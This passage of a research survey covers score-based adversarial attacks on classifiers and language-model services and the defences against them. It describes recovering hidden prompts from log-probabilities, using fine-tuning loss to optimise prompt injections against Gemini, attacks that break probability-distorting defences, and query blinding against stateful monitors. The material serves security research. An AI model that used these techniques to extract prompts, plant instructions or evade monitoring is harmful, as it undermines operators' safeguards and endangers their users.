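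A correlation across networks doesn't establish that dimension causes vulnerability. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce dimension, and adversarial training could lower dimension and raise robustness separately. The threshold of 0.9 may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7, so the threshold selects unusually extreme images for them but ordinary ones for a standard network.

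The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human figure comes from photographs while the network's comes from a search through all possible images. People can recognise a cat through slight noise in every pixel, so the set of images they would call a cat extends at least a little way in every direction. The ellipsoid also doesn't explain why networks with about 250 dimensions still fail on more than a quarter of attacked images, since its term for d is already 470 at 250 dimensions, close to the 510 at 10.

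### How the explanations fit together

Several of these explanations support one another. Ilyas and colleagues point out that robust training discards non-robust features. This leaves less usable information in each image, so a robust network should need more images, as Schmidt and colleagues found. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that synthetic images help by bringing the set of images a network accepts closer to the real ones. In Gorton and Lewis's account of the relabelled images, adversarial changes activate overlapping combinations of features that are useful on real images.

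Each explanation also makes a prediction that does not follow from the others:

| Proposed cause | Distinctive prediction | Evidence from real images |
|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional geometry | A classifier's error rate limits its robustness, however it was trained | The limit is too loose to explain networks on MNIST |
| Too little data | Robust accuracy keeps improving with more data after clean accuracy levels off | Supported on SVHN |
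| Non-robust features | Networks can learn real classes from adversarial changes alone | Supported on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet animals |
| Superposition | Giving each feature its own direction removes the adversarial examples it causes | Tested only in toy networks |
| High-dimensional classes | Lowering the dimension makes a network robust, whatever method achieves it | Only a correlation so far |

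Researchers disagree mainly about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data and the changes the attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its direction. The partly robust networks of 2019 support the explanation based on data, since changing only the training images was enough to produce them. But those images came from a robust network's internal representation, so training on them may also have passed on part of that network's arrangement of features. Salvatore and colleagues object that ignoring certain features would not explain why robust networks shrink the whole set of images they assign to a class.

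## Scores exposed by deployed services, since 2019

Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision returned scores because their customers wanted them. In 2019, two security researchers found an email filter that also exposed its scores to the senders it was meant to block. Companies that sell access to language models now face a similar choice about how many of their models' probabilities to show, and researchers have found other signals that partly replace hidden probabilities.

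### The Proofpoint spam filter

Proofpoint sells software that filters companies' email. Its filter wrote spam scores into each message's headers, the technical information that most mail programs hide. Normally, only the receiving company would see them. But if a message was sent to a nonexistent address, the filter could score it and pass it to the company's mail server, which bounced it back to the sender with the scores attached.

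Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected messages scored by Proofpoint's email filter and used them to train a substitute, which they call a "copy-cat model" in a description reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019). They presented the work at DerbyCon, a security conference, and published the code. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, they used what they learned from the substitute to get malicious emails past the live filter.

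Scores made evading a spam filter much easier than it had been in Graham-Cumming's 2004 experiment, where the sender learned only whether each message had arrived. A sender who sees the score can compare two messages that differ by one word and learn how much that word helps, even if the filter blocks both.

The flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities in March 2020 as CVE-2019-20634. In its reply, Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company accepted that the flaw affected every version of its email protection product. It argued, however, that the scores were of limited use to an attacker:

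- They were interim scores from one spam engine, called MLX, and the product did not use them directly to block spam.
- Most customers also used a newer engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient.
- Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes.
- MLX only detected spam, and other parts of the product looked for viruses and malware.

Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and some of these points are stronger than others. An interim score can still guide an attacker if it tends to correlate with the final decision. Frequent updates make a copy outdated, but they probably don't change how the filter treats most ordinary words, and an attacker could collect new scores. The newer engine is a more serious obstacle, because an attacker who learns to evade MLX still has to get past a second filter that scores each recipient's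 mail differently.

INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists a severity of 3.7 out of 10, or "low", on version 3 of the standard scale. On the older version 2, the flaw scores 4.3, or "medium". Proofpoint's own rating counted a difficult attack and a small loss of confidential information, but no damage to the system's integrity, which helps explain the low score. The rating therefore covers the leaked scores but not any malicious email that gets through because of them.

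Proofpoint recommended that customers set the filter to reject mail for nonexistent recipients, which prevents the bounces. Customers could also stop adding the header. This would not make the filter less effective, and it would affect only the few people who used the header to see the scores in other systems.

### Log-probabilities in language models

A language model generates its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 or more. At each step, the model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

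A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. If the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.705, its log-probability is −0.35. Logarithms are convenient because adding the log-probabilities of successive tokens gives the log-probability of the whole phrase. If a model writes "speed" with a probability of 0.4 and then "limit" with a probability of 0.9, the log-probabilities are −0.92 and −0.11. Their sum is about −1.02, which corresponds to a probability of 0.36 for the phrase. With the sign reversed, this sum is the cross-entropy loss for the phrase.

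Developers use language models' log-probabilities for the same reasons that users of image classifiers want probabilities. In a forum post titled *GPT-5.1/5.2*, one developer describes using log-probabilities as a "lightweight" measure of confidence when a model sorts items into categories.

Log-probabilities are just as useful to an attacker. When a model is asked whether a photograph contains a fish, the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" is the margin between the two answers. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the margin is 2.2. Any score-based attack on image classifiers will therefore work in principle.

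### What log-probabilities reveal about a model

Log-probabilities can also reveal facts about the model and its instructions. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a list of D numbers, called its hidden state, that represents the text so far. It multiplies these numbers by a fixed table of weights to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary. Since D is much smaller than the vocabulary, most of the logits can be calculated from the others.

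The toy road-sign classifier has the same kind of redundancy, because two pixels determine all three of its logits. The speed-limit logit always equals 0.8 times the "stop" logit minus 1.2 times the "yield" logit. In a language model, someone who collects enough log-probabilities can find D by counting how many of them vary independently. Companies often keep this design detail secret.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used this redundancy to recover hidden prompts, the instructions that a company places before the user's text. These instructions may contain private information. GPT-3.5 Turbo has 100,277 tokens in its vocabulary, but an earlier estimate of its hidden state's size implied that about 4,600 log-probabilities would contain all the information in its output at each step.

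They trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from these compressed outputs. On Llama 2 Chat, a model with public weights, this second model recovered 51.1% of prompts exactly when given the log-probabilities for 64 tokens of the answer. With only one token, a version of the method recovered 24.3%, about as many as the best earlier technique. Success rates ranged from 60.5% for programming requests to 13.0% for a collection of conversations. Prompts were also harder to recover from a newer Llama model. These tests show how much information log-probabilities can hold, but the researchers did not run them on a commercial service.

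Returning log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens doesn't necessarily hide those of the rest. OpenAI's interface has had a setting called logit bias, which lets a customer add a number to any token's logit. As in label-only attacks, an attacker can recover a withheld number by finding the point where the answer changes. In the road-sign example, "stop" has a log-probability of −0.35, and "yield" needs a bias of 1 to become equally likely, so the log-probability of "yield" without the bias must be −1.35.

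### Which services still return them

Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) report in *Fun-tuning* that Cohere and GooseAI returned log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, and some other providers returned none. They also report that several companies had recently stopped returning log-probabilities or begun returning fewer, which made attacks based on them harder.

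By late 2026, the main providers differed in what they returned, and OpenAI's policy also varied by model. *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of OpenAI's interfaces, still describes an option to return up to 20 log-probabilities for each token of the answer. It lists GPT-6 Astra among the available models but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting, so GPT-6 Astra may not return log-probabilities.

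The rules for some slightly older models are clearer. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 return log-probabilities only at their default setting, in which they answer without reasoning first. Requesting log-probabilities with reasoning turned on produces an error, as does requesting them from the original GPT-5 models at any setting.

Customers have had trouble getting log-probabilities even where OpenAI's documentation allows them. In a forum thread titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that GPT-5.4 returned an error when asked for the alternatives to each token. A different request returned the log-probability of the chosen token but an empty list of alternatives. This could be a fault rather than a deliberate restriction.

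Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states that this interface ignores logit bias and requests for log-probabilities, and always leaves the log-probability field of the response empty.

The evidence on Google is weaker. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin asked about Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface and learned that it did not yet support log-probabilities. The answer does not cover Google's own interface for Gemini, which may have different rules.

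| Service | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, where the model supports them | Up to 20 for each token |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off, which is the default |
| Original GPT-5 models | None |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | None |
| Gemini, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | None, according to the forum reply |

### Probabilities from repeated answers

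A language model usually picks tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. A customer can therefore estimate a probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt a score in a similar way from the labels of noisy copies of an image, but here the randomness comes from the model's sampling.

Detecting small changes by sampling answers takes many queries. Darkening one pixel of the toy stop sign lowered the probability of "stop" from 0.705 to 0.699. An attacker would need nearly 12,000 answers for each version of the image just to bring the typical sampling error down to the size of that difference. An attacker who can see log-probabilities needs only two queries, one for each version. Hiding log-probabilities therefore reduces what an attacker can learn from each query, unless the attacker finds a better substitute.

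### The loss reported during fine-tuning

Labunets and colleagues found an exposed score in a fine-tuning service. Several companies offer such services, which let customers train a model further on their own examples. The customer supplies inputs with the desired outputs, and the service reports the loss during training so that the customer can see whether the training is working.

That loss is higher when the model gives the desired output a lower probability. If the road-sign classifier were available for fine-tuning and the customer gave "yield" as the desired answer for the stop sign, the reported loss would be 1.349, which is minus the log-probability of "yield". Training normally changes the loss by altering the weights, but with a learning rate close to zero the weights hardly change, so the reported loss describes the original model.

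Google's service for its Gemini models returned losses in a shuffled order, so Labunets and colleagues had to work out which loss belonged to which example. They also had to infer part of the formula from experiments, and found the reported values noisy. They could still use the losses to guide a search for text that would make Gemini follow instructions hidden in a document. On a standard test of such attacks, they succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time, depending on the model.

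Labunets and colleagues reported their findings to Google in November 2024, and in early April 2025 Google stopped allowing very small learning rates and began requiring at least four examples in each training batch, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single input. Both changes also restrict developers who adjust these settings for legitimate reasons. Labunets and colleagues argue that this conflict between security and usefulness is hard to avoid, because customers need some measure of loss to judge how well training is going.

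OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service to the public. According to its *Deprecations* page, new customers lost access in May 2026 and inactive ones in July, and the remaining customers won't be able to start new training after January 6, 2027. OpenAI doesn't link this decision to attacks, but the closure will remove the training loss as a possible signal for attackers.

### Asking the model to compare two inputs

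Attackers can also use the model's ordinary answers as a substitute for its output probabilities. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) first tried asking Qwen2.5-VL-72B to rate, from 1 to 100, its confidence that an image contained a dog. It nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95. A small change to the image rarely changed the rating, so the ratings hid an attacker's progress, as heavily rounded probabilities do.

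Comparisons worked better. When the researchers showed the model two versions of an image and asked which was less likely to contain the dog, its answers generally agreed with its logits, which they could read because Qwen's weights are public. The model sometimes chose the wrong image, but only when the two logits were close. More often, it failed to detect an improvement, which slows an attack but doesn't send it in the wrong direction.

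Random search can work from comparisons, without numeric scores. Zhang and colleagues ran Square Attack, a random search method, using the model's own comparison of two images instead of the margin. This also avoids the main difficulty of label-only attacks, because the model can compare two images even when both are far from the decision boundary.

The researchers tested the attack on 57 ImageNet photographs that every target model had recognised correctly. Each attack had a perturbation budget of 32/255 and could use up to 1,000 queries. An attack succeeded if the model then classified the object as absent from the photograph. They also tried starting from images made with three CLIP models as substitutes. The table gives the success rates, with a dash where the researchers had no access to log-probabilities.

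| Model | Comparisons | Log-probabilities | Transfer alone | Transfer, then comparisons | Transfer, then log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 92.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 45.6% | 57.9% | 71.9% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 10.5% | 63.2% | 70.2% | 80.7% |
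| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | – | 71.9% | 80.7% | – |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | – | 35.1% | 59.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | – | 49.1% | 56.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | – | 31.6% | 64.9% | – |

Log-probabilities were much more useful than comparisons for five of the six models that returned them. The exception was the larger Llama model, which was fooled on 16 images by attacks using comparisons and on only six by attacks using log-probabilities. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this reversal. After a transfer attack, log-probabilities did better on that model too, so the reversal may be weak evidence of how useful the two signals are in general.

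Attackers without log-probabilities usually did better with transfer than with comparisons, but adding comparisons improved the transfer attack on nine of the ten models. The largest gain was on Claude Opus 4, where the success rate roughly doubled. This combination is the more relevant threat to services that hide log-probabilities completely.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack with comparisons. The Qwen results support this, since the smallest model could not compare the images and chose the first one. But the results for the two Llama models differ by only one image, and the small Haiku was the easiest Claude model to fool. With log-probabilities, the largest Qwen and Llama models were harder to fool than the smaller ones. Larger models may therefore give attackers a better signal without being less robust.

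The attack was also allowed changes as large as 32/255, which are easy to see. In one example, GPT-5 mini's output mentioned a purple square covering part of a fish. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so success rates may differ for current ones. In tests on text, comparisons worked about as well as log-probabilities or better, both for planting instructions in documents and for bypassing models' safety rules.

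To remove this signal, a provider would have to train the model to refuse some comparisons, rather than just delete a field from its responses. But people have many ordinary reasons to ask which of two pictures shows something more clearly.

### What is known about real attackers

All of these results come from researchers. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes case studies from a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies the Proofpoint case as an exercise by researchers at Silent Break Security (*ProofPoint Evasion*). The case shows that a widely used product leaked scores and that skilled people could exploit them, but not that spammers did.

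The original catalogue, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), was updated in July 2026 and grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. The collection of public models and data, for example, is graded as realized. An attacker could use these to build a substitute model, but could also collect them for other reasons. The grades also don't measure frequency, so a technique criminals have used once could have the same grade as one they use every day.

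Some attacks evaded deployed models without relying on returned scores. In PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a red team, which attacks a system to test its security, obtained the target model and its data. With full access to the model, the team made its adversarial examples offline and then checked that they worked on the live service, so hiding the service's probabilities would not have prevented the attack.

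In another case on PromptRiskDB, phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, got past a model that looks for visual copies of well-known brands. Other parts of the detection system caught them. The attackers could have altered the pages by trial and error, so the evasion doesn't show that they followed the model's scores.

None of these cases is a confirmed example of criminals using returned scores to find adversarial examples, and they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attackers don't do it, because a spam message that gets through with the help of a copied model looks much like one that gets through by luck. A company that discovers an attacker used a copied model also has little reason to publish the finding.

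There are also reasons to expect such attacks to be uncommon. Graham-Cumming doubted that many spammers would send thousands of messages to defeat one person's filter, and an attacker who can succeed with a simple trick doesn't need to estimate a gradient. Demonstrations by researchers are good evidence that a leaked score can be exploited, which justifies an easy fix such as dropping an email header. They do much less to justify a difficult fix, because its benefit depends on how many attackers would otherwise have used the scores.

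## Distorting returned probabilities and monitoring queries, since 2020

A service can also keep returning probabilities and either alter them to mislead anyone who compares them or look for customers whose queries resemble an attack. Defences that alter the probabilities mostly leave the predicted label unchanged, and most of the evidence for them comes from attacks that the defences' own designers chose.

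### Adding noise to each query

Score-based attacks compare the scores a model gives to slightly different images. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, made this comparison unreliable by adding fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel before the model sees the image. The attacker then can't tell whether a score changed because of their edit or the noise.

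How well this works depends on how large the noise is relative to the attacker's step. In the toy stop sign, the margin between "stop" and "yield" is 3a − b. If the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each pixel, the difference between two returned margins has a standard deviation of about 0.089. Darkening pixel a by 0.01 lowers the margin by only 0.03, which the noise usually hides.

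The attacker can take a larger step. Darkening a by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.3, more than three times the typical noise. The attacker can also send each image k times and average the answers, as in EOT. Averaging divides independent noise by √k, so nine copies of each image reduce it to about 0.03, but the comparison then takes 18 queries instead of two.

Both remedies have drawbacks on real networks. Larger steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. Qin and colleagues found that NES failed on 5.1% of ImageNet images with a step of 0.01 and on 22.8% with a step of 0.05. Averaging requires more queries per step. With the total fixed at 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers still raised Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 69.9% to 87.9%, but NES did slightly worse on ImageNet with averaging, probably because it could take fewer steps.

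Qin and colleagues also derived a limit on the attacker's remaining error that stays above zero however many answers the attacker averages. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that this is an upper limit, whereas a defender needs a lower limit to know that the error can't fall below some level.

Input noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. Noise was more useful when combined with adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to it. On CIFAR-10, the strongest version of Square Attack that Qin and colleagues tried failed on 49.9% of images against an adversarially trained network and on 73.0% after they added noise, which lowered accuracy on ordinary images by two points.

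Another method, Boundary Defense, adds noise to the logits, which can also change the label when the margin is small. If each logit gets noise with a standard deviation of 1, "yield" scores higher than "stop" on the toy sign about 24% of the time. In the tests reported in *Random Logit Scaling*, noise of this size lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 2.2 points.

### Reversing the slope of the score

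Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, avoided random noise. Their defence, AAA, changes the logits after the model has chosen its label, so that the margin appears to rise when it is really falling. Reversing the whole curve would make the least certain answers look the most certain, so AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6 and reverses the slope within each one. In the simplest version, AAA-linear, the target for the returned margin is

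2 × (midpoint of the interval) − true margin

A true margin of 5 lies in the interval from 0 to 6, and reflecting it around the midpoint, 3, gives a target of 1. If the attacker finds a change that lowers the true margin to 4, the target rises to 2. Square Attack discards the change because the margin appears to have increased.

AAA is also designed to keep the top probability close to the value temperature scaling would give. It searches for logits that best satisfy both aims, so the returned margins follow the formula only approximately.

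Square Attack, with 2,500 queries and a perturbation budget of 8/255, reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.8% to 0.09% without a defence and to 80.6% with AAA-linear. An adversarially trained network kept 67.4% accuracy. AAA also reduced the calibration error from 3.52% to 2.46%, but the comparison was with an uncalibrated network, so temperature scaling alone might have done as well or better.

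An attacker who knows about AAA-linear can look for changes that raise the returned margin. When Chen, Huang and colleagues tried this, accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. They proposed a second version, AAA-sine, in which the returned margin follows a smooth wave, rising in some parts of each interval and falling in others. Neither the ordinary attack nor the reversed one reduced its accuracy below 76% within 100 queries.

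### Switching direction

Two teams broke AAA-sine with the same idea. The attacker tries to lower the returned margin until several attempts in a row fail, then tries to raise it until several in a row fail again, and keeps alternating.

Suppose an attacker uses this method against AAA-linear when the true margin is 10, so the returned margin is 8. The attacker first looks for higher values, which moves the returned margin towards 12 as the true margin falls towards 6. Just below 6, the returned margin drops to nearly zero, so the attacker rejects that step. After enough failures, the attacker switches to looking for lower values and can accept the drop. Switching back to higher values then takes the true margin from 6 down to zero, where the label flips. Alternating gets the attacker past each peak and dip of the AAA-sine wave in much the same way.

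*Random Logit Scaling* calls this the Pendulum attack. On a CIFAR-10 network protected by AAA-sine, switching after ten failures raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks averaged 2,946 queries with switching, compared with 115 for the ordinary version. The 100-query test therefore ended long before the switching attack would typically succeed.

### Dashed Line Defense

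Alternating works because AAA's curve has long stretches that go in one direction. Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense, published in February 2026, to remove them. It also uses intervals of length 6. If s is the start of the interval and u is how far the true margin lies above s, the returned margin is one of

- upper branch: s + 1.8 + 0.7u
- lower branch: s + 1.8 − 0.3u

The defence divides each interval into 50 narrow stripes and uses the two branches in turn. Near a true margin of 4, this gives:

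| True margin | Branch | Returned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Lower | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | Upper | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | Lower | 0.66 |
| 3.7 | Upper | 4.39 |

An attacker looking for lower returned margins would move from a true margin of 3.9 to 3.8, because the returned margin drops from 4.53 to 0.66. But every smaller true margin in the interval gives a returned margin above 0.66, so the attacker gets stuck. An attacker looking for higher values gets stuck in a similar way on the upper branch, where the returned margin rises with the true one.

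Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks had classified correctly, using Square Attack with a budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They tried four tactics: the standard one, switching direction, accepting an apparently worse image half the time, and simulated annealing, which accepts worse images with a probability that shrinks over time. The table gives the accuracy a WideResNet retained.

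| Tactic | No defence | Input noise (0.02) | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Switching direction | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accepting worse images | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Lowest of the four | 1.6% | 53.1% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 60.9% |

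Dashed Line Defense had its lowest accuracy, 60.9%, under simulated annealing, a weak attack that left even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy. The test is therefore little evidence of how well the defence would work against a strong attack designed for it.

Such an attack seems easy to design, because the formula can be reversed. Within each interval, the lower branch gives values up to s + 1.8 and the upper branch gives only values above that. A returned margin of 0.66 must therefore come from the lower branch, and an attacker can solve 1.8 − 0.3u = 0.66 to get the true margin, 3.8. A returned margin of 4.53 must come from the upper branch, and the true margin is 3.9. Anyone who knows the two settings (the interval length and the 0.3) can undo the defence completely and run the ordinary attack. An attacker who doesn't know them could look for the jumps while moving gradually from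 one image to another. None of the four tactics uses either approach.

Fu and colleagues chose fixed stripes because they saw a danger in picking the branch at random. An attacker could repeat a query until two different answers appeared, take the larger one as the upper branch, and follow that branch down.

### Random Logit Scaling

Some defenders prefer randomness because it leaves attackers no fixed formula to reverse. Random Logit Scaling, from July 2026, multiplies all the logits by a new random number for each query, for example between 0.5 and 10. Like temperature scaling, this never changes the label. The toy stop sign might get a probability of 0.547 on one query and 0.99995 on the next.

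On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a budget of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on every image without a defence and on 59.9% with this one, using up to 10,000 queries. Averaging brought much of the lost success back:

| Defence | One answer | Average of 10 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise (0.01) | 56.8% | 82.7% | 83.7% |
| Logit noise | 56.5% | 69.9% | 84.4% |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 74.1% |
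| Scaling by 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 73.2% |

*Random Logit Scaling* tests only averaging as an attack on this defence, and averaging may take more queries than necessary. All the logits share the same multiplier, so it cancels when the margin is divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, as in AutoAttack's APGD-DLR loss. This ratio reaches zero exactly where the label flips, and an attacker could compute it from a single query if the service returned three probabilities with enough digits. The shortcut would not work with two classes, because there is no third logit.

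### Gradient Confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues returned to a fixed distortion in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026), but made it depend on the model's gradient. For each query, the defence computes how every logit responds to every pixel. It then searches for probabilities that would point the attacker as far as possible from the true direction, while keeping the same top label and limiting the total change to the probabilities. This adds about 15% to the model's response time.

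With at most 1,000 queries per image, the defense cut the success rate of the L2 version of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 from 87.76% to 4.15%. The L-infinity version's success rate fell less, from 99.38% to 30.71%. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, the L-infinity version succeeded on 33.83% of images against this defense and 26.74% against AAA.

Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on the transformer. Averaging ten answers succeeded on 24.04% of images, and switching direction succeeded on 30.12%. Both did worse than the ordinary attack, so neither is a convincing worst case. Averaging could hardly have helped, because the defence gives the same answer every time. Switching direction was designed for AAA's waves, and it was limited to 1,000 queries, about a third of what a successful Pendulum attack on AAA-sine typically needed.

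The explanation for the defence's success is also incomplete. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction implied by the returned scores was on average 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. Even at 28 degrees, a small step in the implied direction would make 88% of the progress of an equal step in the true direction, since the cosine of 28 degrees is 0.88. By the researchers' theorem, that angle guarantees a wrong decision on only about 16% of very small random steps. Attacks can succeed with estimates more than 88 degrees off, so the low success rates may be due more to irregular jumps between one answer and the next than to the angle. An attacker might be able to smooth out these jumps by averaging over slightly different images, but the adaptive tests did not try this.

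### What honest users receive

Javeri and colleagues compared the probabilities on 1,000 ImageNet images before and after each defence by adding up the absolute changes across all classes. *Random Logit Scaling* measured calibration error on CIFAR-10, where the undefended network's error was 2.68%.

| Defence | Average total change, ImageNet | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise (0.01) | 0.11 | 3.02% |
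| Logit noise | 0.26 | 2.63% |
| AAA-sine | 0.28 | 2.20% |
| Random Logit Scaling (0.5 to 10) | 0.33 | 4.01% |
| Gradient Confusion | 0.58 | Not measured |

Probabilities sum to one, so a total change of 0.58 means the defence moved 0.29 of the probability from some classes to others. A true confidence of 0.90 might be returned as 0.61. Gradient Confusion changed all 1,000 answers by at least 0.07, while each of the other defences left some almost unchanged.

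Calibration error can hide such changes because it averages over many images, which lets overconfident answers cancel out underconfident ones. But a customer who sets a confidence threshold needs the probability for each image to be right.

For Dashed Line Defense, Fu and colleagues report only that the margin can move by up to 6. Under the formula, a true margin of 5.9 falls on the lower branch and is returned as 0.03. With two classes, the model would be 99.7% confident, but the customer would see 51%. They suggest a longer interval, and therefore more distortion, where exact scores are less important. A service whose customers don't need exact scores could also return only labels.

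### Attackers who ignore the numbers

AAA, Dashed Line Defense, Random Logit Scaling and Gradient Confusion all leave the model's predicted label unchanged, so, as their designers acknowledge, a label-only attack works exactly as it would on an undefended model. Chen, Huang and colleagues argued that this mattered little in practice, because label-only attacks needed thousands of queries while score-based ones needed dozens.

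That argument no longer holds for untargeted attacks. With a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 59.6% of ImageNet images against a ResNet-50 protected by Random Logit Scaling. With the same perturbation budget and only 1,000 queries, the label-only DPAttack reached 97.5% on an undefended ResNet-50. The two studies used different samples of images, but the gap is large enough that an attacker facing one of these defences would probably do better to ignore the scores and use only the labels.

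Distortion may still help against targeted attacks, where label-only methods often fail. After 2,500 queries of a targeted Square Attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 2.8% without a defence and 91.6% with AAA-linear. However, this test used the ordinary attack, and Chen, Huang and colleagues did not report results for a targeted attack that switches direction.

Input noise, by contrast, can change the label near a decision boundary, which makes a label-only attacker's queries less reliable. None of these defences does much to stop transfer attacks, since an adversarial example made on a substitute model doesn't depend on the returned scores.

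### Storing queries and looking for near-duplicates

Attacks based on queries send many versions of the same image. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a record of each customer's recent queries and checking new ones against it:

1. A small network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. Training gives similar lists to images that look alike, even after a slight shift or rotation.
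2. The service finds the 50 stored lists closest to the new one and averages their distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the service flags the query, clears the record and can close the account.

Storing the lists takes less space than storing the images and reduces the risk to customers' privacy. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if a customer sent them in random order. They noted that a real service might need a lower rate. At 0.1%, a service that receives a million images a day would flag about 1,000 by mistake.

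Two targeted label-only attacks eventually succeeded every time against a monitor that compares each query with 50 earlier ones. NES needed an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections, while the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks were detected once every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for such a monitor. If each detection closes an account, the Boundary Attack needs hundreds of accounts for one adversarial example, so whether this deters attackers depends on what an account costs.

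Blacklight, a later system, computes a set of short codes, called hashes, from each query and stores them to spot near-duplicates. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that both systems may flag innocent customers who send similar images, such as stills from a security camera. It also describes Boundary Detection, which looks for a run of queries whose top two probabilities are nearly equal. An attacker sending such queries is probably close to a successful adversarial example.

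A looser similarity threshold detects more attacks but also flags more innocent customers. Designers usually choose the threshold and the measure of similarity by trial and error. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues analysed this conflict mathematically and derived upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of similarity measures.

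### Getting past the monitor

Chen, Carlini and Wagner also designed attacks on their own monitor, using a technique they called query blinding. The attacker rotates, shifts, crops or brightens each image before sending it, so that the queries look less alike but usually get the same label. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, adding 0.05 to every brightness value moves the image by an L2 distance of 2.77.

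They applied these disguises to NES and also adjusted it to send fewer and more widely spaced queries. Some changes ruined the attack, but NES worked better with changes in brightness than with its usual random noise. Every version still set off at least 100 detections on average. Larger distortions made the gradient estimates worse, so the attack needed more queries and the monitor had more chances to detect it. The most effective disguise used a network trained to make copies that look different from one another but keep the same label, and the monitor still detected the attack.

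The researchers concluded that an attacker could weaken the monitor without defeating it completely. This is better evidence than a test with unmodified attacks, but the researchers were again attacking their own defense. They also had some evidence that a service returning scores would be harder to protect. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reports that at least one label-only attack gets past Blacklight.

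A monitor that needs 50 similar queries also can't flag an attack that finishes sooner, as DPAttack often does. Comparing each query with fewer neighbours would allow earlier detection but would require a stricter threshold to avoid extra false alarms. An attacker can also leave long gaps between queries. Qin and colleagues note that the service would then have to store and search a much longer history, which would take a lot of storage and computation.

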